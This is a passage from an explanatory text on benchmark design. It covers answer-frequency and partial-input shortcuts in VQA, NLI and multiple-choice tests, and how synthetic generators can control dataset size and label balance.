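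### Three kinds of frequency

| What the model learns | Example item | Why guessing works |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer overall | "Is the person wearing shorts?" | Yes is the most common answer in the dataset |
| The most common answer to a type of question | "What sport is this?" | Tennis is right for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is" |
| Wording that tends to go with an answer | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" | People often write contradictions by adding "not" |

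The first two items are questions about photographs. In the third, the model has to decide whether the sentence contradicts a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks.

If a guesser sees only a cue $c$, such as the type of question, the best it can do is give the most common answer for each cue. This scores

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_a P(a\mid c) ,$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of items with that cue and $P(a\mid c)$ is how often $a$ is the right answer to them. With no cue at all, this is the majority-class baseline. A more detailed cue can't lower the best possible score, because the guesser can always ignore the extra detail.

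### Questions about photographs

In visual question answering, a model gets an image and a question about it and must give a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed an open-ended form of the task, and its dataset became the standard benchmark. The dataset's main part has 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs.

Many answers in the VQA dataset could be guessed from the first words of the question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "2" was right for 39% of the questions beginning "How many", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. One cause was that the workers who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only if there was one.

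The leading models also had similar scores on questions with predictable answers. The top four entries in the 2016 VQA challenge were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, but 7.03 points apart on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers. Goyal and colleagues suspected that the models had all learned the same answer frequencies.

Adding a second image to questions partly repaired the dataset. For each question, a worker looked at 24 similar photographs and tried to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question will give the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. But workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. If a question asks the color of a banana, for example, it is hard to find a photograph of one that isn't yellow.

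The repaired dataset, VQA v2, still had similar answer frequencies in its training and test data, so models could still score better by learning which answers were common. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the questions to prevent this. They grouped questions that had the same type and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer white. They put each group entirely into either the training data or the test data. A model might see mostly white objects in training and then be tested on questions whose usual answer is black. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

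The table gives scores in percent. The researchers trained each method afresh on each dataset's own training questions.

| Method | Original VQA | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 27.4 | 24.0 | not reported |
| Most common answer to each question type | 35.1 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 48.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Simple model with the image | 54.4 | 51.6 | 19.7 |
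| NMN | 54.8 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| SAN | 55.9 | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB, the 2016 challenge winner | 61.0 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

On the original dataset, a model that never saw the image scored almost four-fifths as much as the best model that did.

Goyal and colleagues hoped that paired images would separate good models from bad ones, but the results were mixed. On yes/no questions, MCB's lead over another model, HieCoAtt, grew from 1.2 points on the original dataset to 5.6 on the new one, VQA v2. In overall accuracy, though, the models stayed in the same order, and the range across the simple model, NMN and SAN shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4. The simple model and NMN were only 0.01 points apart on VQA v2's roughly 214,000 questions, so the problem was not a shortage of questions.

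VQA-CP did separate these models, with NMN leading the simple model by 7.7 points and overtaking SAN. NMN also overtook SAN when Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the original dataset. With around 220,000 test questions, sampling error is far too small to explain these differences. However, whole groups of answers moved together, so dividing the groups differently might have given somewhat different gaps.

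Whether VQA-CP gives the truer ranking is also debatable. Relying on answer frequencies from training is sensible when the test answers have similar frequencies, but it severely lowers a model's score on VQA-CP. A model could even score higher by avoiding answers that were common in training, which isn't visual understanding either. VQA-CP is better evidence of how much a model depends on answer frequencies than of how well it understands images.

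### Easy types of question that dominate a score

A dataset can also favour some models through its mix of question types. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) introduced TDIUC, a dataset of 1.65 million questions in 12 types, and scored each type separately. About 40% of the questions ask whether an object is present. Another 22% are "absurd" questions about objects that aren't in the picture, for which the right answer is "does not apply". Only 521 questions ask what an object can be used for.

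A simple network called MLP beat MCB on overall accuracy, 81.1% to 79.2%, but MCB won 65.8% to 60.9% when Kafle and Kanan averaged the 12 question types equally. The order reversed because MLP scored 12.5 points higher on the absurd questions. That difference accounts for about 2.8 points of overall accuracy, more than MLP's whole lead. A model given only the question had learned which questions were usually absurd. It scored 96.7% on the absurd questions, but only 6.8% on the same questions when they were genuine ones about another image.

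As with balanced accuracy, equal weighting can make the average noisy. Kafle and Kanan also report that a version of MCB with attention overtakes another model, RAU, on the equally weighted average, but by only 0.09 points. The rarest question type has only about 160 test questions, and these alone give each average a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Kafle and Kanan also tested the 2016 challenge winner on object-presence questions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. After training on older data, in which 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer yes, it got 86.3% of the yes items and 11.2% of the no items right, which averages slightly below random guessing. After training on TDIUC, the same design scored 95.0% and 92.3%, so it could do the task, and the skewed training data had caused the earlier failure.

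### Models that saw half the input

Natural language inference had a similar problem to visual question answering. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, the best-known dataset, workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and a model that always guesses the most common one scores only about 34%.

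In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" suggested contradiction, and vague words such as "outdoors" suggested entailment. The workers' instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

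In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. On four of them, the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. Results for the other six are below. The MultiNLI figures are for its development set, because its test labels weren't public.

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority-class baseline | Gap | Best published score |
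|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.00% | 34.28% | 34.72 | 89.3% |
| SPR | 86.57% | 65.44% | 21.13 | 80.6% |
| MultiNLI | 55.52% | 35.45% | 20.07 | 80.6% |
| SciTail | 66.56% | 60.04% | 6.52 | 77.3% |
| JOCI | 62.61% | 57.26% | 5.35 | none |
| FN+ | 61.11% | 57.48% | 3.63 | 80.5% |

On SPR, the model that ignored the premise beat every published model that read it.

Removing the easy items from SNLI did not change the ranking of three strong models. Gururangan and colleagues tested the models on the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The models scored 84.7%, 85.8% and 86.5% on the full test and 69.4%, 71.3% and 72.7% on these hard items, so the gap between first and last widened from 1.8 to 3.3 points. But the hard items are only a third of the test, and scores on them are closer to 50%, so the standard error of the gap more than doubles. The wider gap is therefore slightly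 weaker evidence of a difference between the models than the original gap was.

Filtering can also create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes a clue to those labels.

### What a partial-input test can prove

If a model scores well when it sees only half of the input, that half must contain clues to the answer. A model given the full input may not use those clues, but a much lower score on items without them suggests that it does.

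A low score from a model that sees only the hypothesis doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made three copies of every SNLI item, one with each label, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this data, because every hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

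Testing the premise alone would expose this trick, so they also built a version that passes both the premise-only and hypothesis-only tests. The premise and hypothesis each contain a code word, and the two words together determine the label. For instance, if the premise contains A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, neutral when it contains D and contradiction when it contains F. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so neither word predicts the label on its own.

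Feng and colleagues then looked for shortcuts of this kind in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items the first model got wrong. They consider this word useless to a human reader. That is convincing when the word is "camera" and the hypothesis says a boy is crying. It is less convincing when the word is "train" and the hypothesis says a boy is looking at a toy, so some of the gain may be genuine inference.

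### Common answers and yes-bias in language models

Large language models usually don't train on a benchmark's own examples, but some still score close to the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined Tabula-8B, a language model that makes predictions from tables. On 65 of 165 datasets, it did no better than this baseline. It scored 94.9% on predicting strokes, but its gain over the baseline there was negligible or negative.

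A model can score well on a test with unbalanced labels without relying on the most common answer. In BIG-Bench Mistake, models judge whether a step in a piece of reasoning is correct, and most steps are. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) reports 94.4% accuracy for a method based on Qwen3.5-27B. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, is 92.6%, so the method can clearly distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

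Yes-no bias persists, but its direction and cause vary. *VaPR* (2025) found that several open models that read images, including versions of Qwen2.5VL, favoured "yes" even when the answer was "no". Further training on preferred and rejected answers made them say "no" more often than "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten leading models in 1.35 million trials. It separated agreement with the proposal from a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the option printed first. Biases were widespread but varied by model, and the largest apparent ones came almost entirely from the wording or layout. Since moral dilemmas have no answer key, these results don't measure how much the bias would lower a benchmark score.

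### Answer positions

Strong models have mostly stopped favouring particular answer positions on questions with a clear right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by at most 2 points. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers but gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests inconsistency rather than a preference for one position.

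Some position bias remains on questions with no right answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five options 22.1% of the time on questions about escalating a conflict, where an even split would be 20%. The bias is worse in reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in every reward model it tested.

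The problem also appears when models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions, and almost all of them put the correct answer in position D too rarely. Gemini models favoured B and C, and Llama models often favoured A. A model could beat chance on such questions by never choosing D, unless the developer shuffled the options first.

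### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Shuffling the options doesn't help if the correct one is recognisable from its content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models only the answer options from 400 legal questions, with the correct one in each of the four positions in turn. The models' average scores stayed within 2.2 points of those for the original order, so position hardly mattered.

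This problem has persisted as models have improved. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three popular benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science.

Some of this success plainly comes from shortcuts. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked.

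But Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. The models often tried to work out what the question must have been. On ARC, when a model tried this and got the answer right, the question it guessed matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. Working out a missing question takes knowledge and reasoning, which the benchmark is partly meant to test. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had also seen the questions in training.

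Answer options can also make models look more alike. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers on 2,576 medical questions. Removing the options increased the larger models' average lead from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the lead widened in all six pairs.

Random guessing could produce about that much narrowing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$. This shrinks every gap between models to three-quarters of its size, and three-quarters of 13.4 is 10.05. But random guessing can add at most 25 points to a score, and removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 points, so the models must have been getting more from the options than a chance to guess.

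### Images that models do not need

Current image benchmarks have much the same problem as the first VQA dataset. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, have the answer 2. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between patterns in the benchmark and knowledge from earlier training as reasons a model might answer correctly without the images or video. To measure the effect of the patterns, they trained a text-only model on four-fifths of the test questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this until they had scored it on every question. This training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of university subjects, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the images. Knowledge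 from GPT-4o's earlier training is the more likely explanation for that result, and rebalancing the answers would do little about it.

Stronger models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. Part of this is chance, especially on yes/no questions. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which chance can't explain.

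The evidence is mixed on whether removing such questions changes the ranking. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) started with 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks. They removed items that models could often answer from the text, items that nearly every model got right, and faulty items, which left 7,262. The ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They report that the benchmark separated models 78% better, but their measure appears to be the standard deviation of the scores divided by the mean, which rises automatically when scores fall.

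Asadi and colleagues compared only three models on three benchmarks. They removed every question that any of the models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark and changed the models' order on two of them. This filter is harsh because, on four-option questions, at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right 58% of the time. Many of the discarded questions may therefore have needed the image.

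One of the reversals, on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, was between two models that were 0.4 points apart before the filtering and 2 points apart after it. Both gaps are within the noise. The other was on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full set of 1,730 questions and trailed it by 1.1 on the 428 left after filtering. The 1.1-point deficit is also within the noise, but the loss of the 8-point lead probably isn't. The two studies are compatible, because 27 models of very different ability are much harder to reorder than two or three close rivals.

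Newer benchmarks show that designers can largely avoid the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which models score 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions when the image is removed. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four of them all three times. Most of the 67 were questions with two possible answers, and the model got questions of that kind right about as often as random guessing would.

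## How a synthetic generator fixes the size and balance of a dataset

Designers usually find shortcuts in human-written questions only after the dataset exists. A synthetic generator lets them prevent many shortcuts in advance, but only if they design it to do so. A program that draws items at random may not produce the intended mix of answers, and correcting the overall mix can still leave a shortcut in place.

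Questions about directed graphs show how this happens. A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way arrows, called edges. Suppose each graph has six nodes, including X and Y, and the question is whether a path along the arrows leads from X to Y. Each node can point to any of the other five, so there are 30 possible edges.

### From parameters to finished items

*RLVE* (2025), a paper on training language models with generated problems, defines a generator of this kind as an input template, a program that samples problems to fill it, and a verifier that checks answers. A difficulty level controls the sampling, for instance by setting the length of a list that the model must sort. Building a whole dataset takes seven steps:

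1. The designer chooses the parameters, such as six nodes, eight edges and 300 items.
2. The program samples a hidden structure. Here it picks eight of the 30 possible edges at random.
3. A solver computes the answer. It marks X, then marks every node that an edge from a marked node leads to, and repeats this until it finds no new nodes. The answer is yes if it has marked Y.
4. The program renders the structure as an item, for example by listing the edges in random order and adding the question.
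5. A filter discards unsuitable items, such as ambiguous ones.
6. A further check discards duplicates.
7. The program saves each item's parameters, along with the random seed, the number that determines all its random choices.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) used much the same procedure to make roughly a million questions about 100,000 pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The hidden structure is a list of three to ten objects with their positions, sizes, colours and materials, which graphics software turns into a picture. Each question has a small program that computes the answer from the list, so nobody has to look at the picture. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects and counts them.

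A solver needs exact definitions, which ordinary words often lack. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to define "left" and "behind" in a way that matched how people use them, so they used a geometric rule. One object is behind another if it is further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground. They also left a small gap between objects so that the answer would rarely be unclear from the picture.

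The filter removes questions that have no single answer and questions that include unnecessary information. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the scene contains only one cube, the question can be answered without finding the sphere, so it is easier than it looks. The program chooses a question's parameters one at a time and abandons a combination as soon as the scene rules it out. Generating questions at random and discarding the bad ones would have taken far too long, because a question can have up to 19 parameters and most combinations are bad.

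A correct solver doesn't guarantee a correct item, because the template may ask for something other than what the solver computes. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators, one of which asks for the shortest path through a grid. The sample item in the paper first asks for a sequence of directions, such as "right right down", and then for the length of the path, but the stored answer is a sequence of directions. A confusing template like this can affect every item made from it, not just one.

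Saving the seed lets other researchers recreate the dataset as long as the software hasn't changed, so Lacoste and colleagues also fix the version of the code and package it with the software it needs. Researchers can also use the saved parameters to check whether a model's errors are concentrated in, for example, the graphs with the most edges.

### The mix of answers that random drawing produces

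With two edges, there are 435 possible graphs. The direct edge from X to Y is in 29 of them, and another four have a two-step path through one of the other nodes. So the answer is yes for 33 graphs, or 7.6%. Counting all the possible graphs with more edges gives the following shares. The last column is the average number of random graphs needed to collect 30 with each answer.

| Edges | Share of graphs with a path from X to Y | Draws for 30 yes and 30 no |
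|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.6% | 153 |
| 6 | 36.2% | 83 |
| 8 | 55.1% | 69 |
| 10 | 72.1% | 108 |
| 12 | 84.8% | 197 |

If a designer balances the answers by adjusting only the number of edges, a model can often guess the answer correctly from the edge count. Mixing these five kinds of graph equally gives 53.5% yes, but a model can score 71.2% without looking for a path by answering yes whenever a graph has eight or more edges. The same rule still scores 70.6% when the total is forced to exactly 150 yes and 150 no, because most of the yes graphs are still dense and most of the no graphs are still sparse.

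The generator can fix this by balancing yes and no answers separately at each number of edges. A 300-item test would have 30 yes graphs and 30 no graphs with four edges, 30 of each with six, and so on. Any rule based only on the number of edges would then score 50%.

### Four ways to set the balance

The simplest method, *rejection sampling*, is to generate items freely and discard those whose class is already full. If a class has share $s$ among random items, collecting $c$ items of that class takes $c/s$ draws on average, so an answer that occurs 1% of the time takes about 100 draws per item. The balanced graph test needs about 610 draws for 300 items, which a computer can make almost instantly. The number of draws matters more when each one is slow, so it is best to reject an item before rendering it.

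Rejection sampling has the advantage that, within each class and number of edges, the accepted graphs are still a random sample of all qualifying graphs. Johnson and colleagues used it to make the answers roughly equally common within each *question family*, a group of questions built from the same template. They then checked the result with a model that was given the question but not the picture. On questions about an object's size, colour, material and shape, it scored close to 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 33.3%, which is what random guessing would score with two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes.

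A second method is to choose the label first and then build an item to fit it. Lacoste and colleagues pick a letter, then have a computer draw it in a random font, position and colour. No items have to be discarded, and the method works well because any letter can have almost any appearance. The designer can fix the exact number of each label, or choose each label at random and accept some variation. With 300 random yes/no labels, the share of yes would typically be about 3 percentage points away from 50%.

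Choosing the label first is riskier when the answer depends on the item's structure, as when the question is whether a graph has a path from X to Y. To build a yes graph, a program could draw a path from X to Y and add other edges at random. To build a no graph, it could leave X without any outgoing edges. Every no label would be correct, but a model could score 100% just by checking whether any edge leaves X. A better method is to choose a random group of nodes that includes X but not Y, and forbid edges from the group to the other nodes. Even so, neither the yes method nor this no method makes every qualifying graph equally likely. For instance, a graph with several paths from X to Y can be built from any of those paths, so it will appear too often.

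The third method sets *quotas*, or fixed numbers of items, for every combination of label and difficulty. The balanced graph test does this if difficulty means the number of edges. However, 53% of the yes graphs in that test have a direct edge from X to Y, so answering yes only when that edge is present would score about 77%. Quotas based on path length wouldn't work for both labels, because a no graph has no path from X to Y. One solution is to count the rounds the solver runs before it reaches Y or runs out of new nodes, which is defined for both answers. The designer can then exclude graphs with a direct edge and match the remaining yes and no graphs on the number of rounds.

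Each extra property multiplies the number of combinations. Two labels, five edge counts and three levels of search length make 30 combinations, and the rarest one largely determines how much computation generation takes. Some combinations may be impossible, because a graph with very few edges, for example, can't require a long search.

The fourth method makes pairs of items that differ by one edit and have opposite answers. A program can take a yes graph, find an edge that every path from X to Y uses, and move it where it doesn't create a new path. The program should move the edge rather than delete it, because deleting it would leave each yes graph with one more edge than its paired no graph. Anything the edit leaves unchanged, including the number of edges, is balanced between the yes and no graphs.

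Goyal and colleagues used this idea for photographs, but a program can search for the second item itself. The search fails when a yes graph has no edge that every path uses. About 98% of yes graphs with four edges have such an edge, but denser graphs more often have a second path that avoids any given edge, so the program has to discard more of them. The pairs it keeps would therefore underrepresent graphs with many alternative paths.

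### Shortcuts that balanced labels leave behind

The test with 30 yes and 30 no graphs at each number of edges still has a large shortcut. If there is a path from X to Y, at least one edge must leave X and at least one must enter Y. A model that answers yes whenever both conditions hold, and no otherwise, gets all the yes graphs right. It also gets about 78% of the no graphs right, namely those where X has no outgoing edge or Y has no incoming one. It therefore scores about 89% overall by checking only the edges at X and Y.

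A filter can remove this shortcut by keeping only graphs in which both conditions hold. Graphs labelled "no" that pass the filter are much rarer, especially among dense graphs, so the generator needs about 2,040 draws instead of about 610. This still takes little compute, and the filtered dataset is a much better test of whether a model can follow a path.

A model could score 89% by checking the ends of a path and doing nothing else. This check is a sensible part of solving the problem, and a good method might begin with it. The easy graphs add little information when comparing models that can follow long paths, but removing them would give the wrong estimate of accuracy on random graphs.

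No list of filters can rule out every shortcut, so a practical check is to train a simple classifier on features that shouldn't be enough to solve the task, such as the number of edges at each node, and measure how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. A high score reveals a shortcut, but a low score doesn't prove that there is none, as was also true of the earlier tests on half the input.

### Why a large generated dataset may contain little information

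A generator can produce a million items as easily as a thousand, but items from the same template resemble each other. With $m$ items per template and a correlation of $r$ between a model's scores on them, the variance grows by the factor $1 + (m-1)r$ from the section on test set size, so $n$ items are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. This is the *effective size* of the test, and the number of templates limits it. If there are $g$ templates, $n = gm$, and as $m$ grows, the effective size approaches $g/r$. The table shows this for 1,000 items.

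| Templates | Items per template | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.3 | Effective size, r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 270 | 131 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 33 | 13 |

The last column uses Qiu's estimate for arithmetic problems. With ten templates and that correlation, even a million items would give no more information than about 14 independent ones. Writing another ten templates would help far more than generating more items, but templates are the part that takes human work. For each of CLEVR's 90 question families, Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings and paid people to rephrase them, which brought the total to about four per family.

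The correlation depends on the model as well as the templates, so a designer can't know it before testing. It also depends on what the parameters change. Stojanovski and colleagues distinguish parameters that affect difficulty or structure from *stylistic* ones, such as variable names. A model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve another with different names, so changing only the names produces many items but little new information.

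Questions about the same picture can also be related, like DROP's questions about the same passage. CLEVR's test set has 149,988 questions about 15,000 pictures, or about ten per picture. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), which tests a rule for deciding whether an updated model should replace the current one, avoided this problem with synthetic data. Sunaryono repeated the decision many times on each real dataset and treated the dataset, rather than the repetition, as the unit for confidence intervals. The synthetic experiment instead used 1,400 separately generated tasks with one decision each, so the decisions were independent.

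Whether this correction applies depends on what the test is meant to measure, as with the subjects in MMLU-Pro. If the test is meant to measure accuracy on this kind of path question, 300 random graphs are 300 independent items. If it is meant to measure skill with graphs in general, all 300 come from one template, and adding more won't show how the model would do on a different template.

### Running out of distinct items

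Small parameter ranges also limit how many different questions a generator can produce. One generator in Stojanovski and colleagues' library asks for the prime factors of a number, by default between 2 and 1,000, so it has only 999 different questions. Their statement that no two generated items are identical therefore can't hold for every generator in the library. A thousand random draws from this one would include about 632 of the 999 questions. If a model trained on those draws, about 63% of the questions in a test made with a new seed would already be in its training data.

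SHAPES, an early dataset of generated questions about pictures, also repeats many of its questions. Johnson and colleagues report that only 244 of its 15,616 questions are distinct. In CLEVR, 853,554 of the 999,968 questions are distinct, and about 12% of the test questions also appear in the training data. Repeated wording does less harm there than in the factorisation task, because the pictures differ and the same question can have different answers.

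Removing duplicates can upset the balance. Suppose a program draws 30 yes graphs and 30 no graphs, each with two edges. There are only 33 possible yes graphs but 402 possible no graphs, so on average about 20 distinct yes graphs and 29 distinct no graphs will remain. The program should therefore check for duplicates before it counts an item towards a quota. Even then, it can collect at most 33 yes graphs of this kind.

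Exact comparison also misses graphs that differ only in their node names. Swapping the names of the four nodes other than X and Y can turn one graph into up to 24. The 33 yes graphs with two edges have only seven different structures. A careful designer would put all versions of a structure in the same set, either training or test. Near-duplicates can be harder to define for images. Lacoste and colleagues trained a network to recognise fonts, then used its mistakes to find and remove fonts that looked almost identical.

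Hand-written tests are limited to much smaller sizes. The first round of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, had just 60 questions, because people had to design each one carefully to prevent shortcuts.

### What existing generators let users set

| Generator | What it makes | Size | Balance of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Questions about pictures of simple objects | About 1 million questions in the published set | Roughly even within each question family |
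| Synbols | Small images of letters and other symbols | Any number of images | Any distribution of symbols, fonts and other properties |
| DIGEN | Tables with ten columns of random numbers | 1,000 rows by default | Half the rows in each class |
| Reasoning Gym | More than 100 kinds of puzzle | Any number of items | Direct control in some tasks, indirect in others |
| BRIDGE's synthetic tasks | Tables with 5 to 40 columns | 103,000 rows per task | Varies from task to task |

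DIGEN balances its classes without discarding any rows. Orzechowski and Moore (2021), in *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers*, built it from 40 mathematical functions. Each function turns ten random numbers into one continuous outcome. The program sorts the rows by this outcome and puts half in each class. Cutting at a different point could produce a 90/10 split, but it would also change the task and its difficulty, because the model would have to recognise the function's extreme values instead of separating high from low.

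Each dataset has 1,000 rows by default, so holding out a fifth leaves a small test set of 200 items. Users can generate larger versions from the same function. Orzechowski and Moore also ran their algorithms on 100 versions of each dataset made with different seeds.

When a dataset's size is fixed, adding more classes leaves fewer items for each one. In Synbols, Lacoste and colleagues made a dataset of 100,000 images in which the task is to identify which of 1,120 fonts was used. Each font gets about 89 images, of which only about 18 are in the test set. The accuracy measured for any single font is therefore imprecise, even though the dataset is large and balanced.

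Reasoning Gym controls the balance of answers directly in one task and indirectly in another. A training configuration for the first task sets `p_solvable` to 0.9, which, judging by its name, is the share of puzzles that have a solution. The grid task instead has a setting called `p_blocked`, 0.4 by default, which controls how many squares are blocked. If there is no path through the grid, the correct answer is "infeasible", so the share of infeasible items depends on both the blocked squares and the size of the grid. The hard version uses grids of 25 to 50 squares a side instead of 5 to 8, so it may have a different share of infeasible items as well as longer paths. A fall in accuracy between the two versions could reflect either change.

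Users can also control the mix of question types. An example in the documentation for the *reasoning gym* package gives counting animals' legs a weight of 2 and reading words drawn with text characters a weight of 1, so two-thirds of the items are leg-counting problems.

The resulting label balance can differ greatly from the setting. In Sunaryono's generator, the rarer class averages 42% of the rows, although the balance parameter for each task is drawn from between 0.05 and 0.5. In 90% of the tasks, the rarer class has between 29% and 50% of the rows.

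This happens because the labels are partly random. The program gives each row a score, multiplies it by a signal strength between 0.05 and 1, and subtracts a cutoff that depends on the balance parameter. A standard S-shaped curve then converts the result into the probability of a positive label. Rows above the cutoff are more likely to be positive, but many rows below it are also positive. If the scores follow a bell curve, a balance parameter of 0.05 gives about 20% positive labels at the strongest signal and about 48% at the weakest. Sunaryono reports the actual balance, but a reader who saw only the setting would think the experiment covered much rarer classes than it did.

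Anyone using such a generator should therefore measure the balance of the finished data. To reach a target share, the program could adjust the cutoff until the average probability matches that share, and then draw the labels.

The ranges of the other parameters also affect how much the methods under test differ. In Sunaryono's pilot runs with strong signals, accepting every update that looked better led to a mistake on only 1 of 59 tasks. After Sunaryono included weaker signals, it led to a mistake on 6 of 58. Sunaryono chose the final settings to aim for an error rate like the one on real data. To build DIGEN, Orzechowski and Moore searched for functions on which some algorithms did well and others badly. DIGEN therefore separates algorithms well, but the size of the gaps partly reflects that search, so it doesn't show how far apart the algorithms would be on typical data.

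### Generators that learn from data

All the generators above compute labels by a known rule, even when the rule includes chance. A *generative model* instead learns to imitate examples. To get a picture of a cat, the user requests one from a trained model and labels the result "cat". The user can generate any number of pictures for each class, but no solver checks that each picture matches its label.

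*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) describes experiments that added such pictures to the training data of image classifiers. Kua and Song used four kinds of generative model on six datasets and compared the classifiers' error rates on real and generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference was 3 points for one generative model and 77 points for another. A large difference could come from wrong labels, or from pictures that show the right subject but don't look like real photographs. Either way, the requested label is much weaker evidence of the correct label than a solver's output.

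Their study also shows how a generator can change the balance of the training data while the test data stay the same. DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin images, has seven classes, and the most common one makes up 67.0% of the training set and 66.9% of the test set. Kua and Song generated equal numbers of images for all seven classes. When they added eight generated images for every real one, the most common class fell to about 20% of the training data.

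In that condition, adding pictures from one generative model lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%. Poor pictures may have caused the drop, but the classifier had also learned from data in which the most common class was much rarer than in the test. Kua and Song argue that the change in balance doesn't explain the losses, because altered copies of real pictures, added in the same equal numbers, raised the accuracy to 78.4%. This comparison shows that the new balance doesn't necessarily cause a loss, but it may still have contributed to this one. Kua and Song acknowledge elsewhere that they can't separate its effect from that of picture quality on this dataset.

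Plain accuracy also doesn't show whether the classifier improved at recognising the rare classes, which balanced accuracy would show. To test the effect of the pictures themselves, researchers could generate them in the same class proportions as the original training data, so that adding them enlarges the training set without changing its balance.

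## Experiments that vary size and balance one at a time

Kua and Song's generated skin images changed the training set size, class balance and picture quality all at once. Generators also let researchers run cleaner experiments by changing one setting and keeping the others the same.

### Crossing the settings

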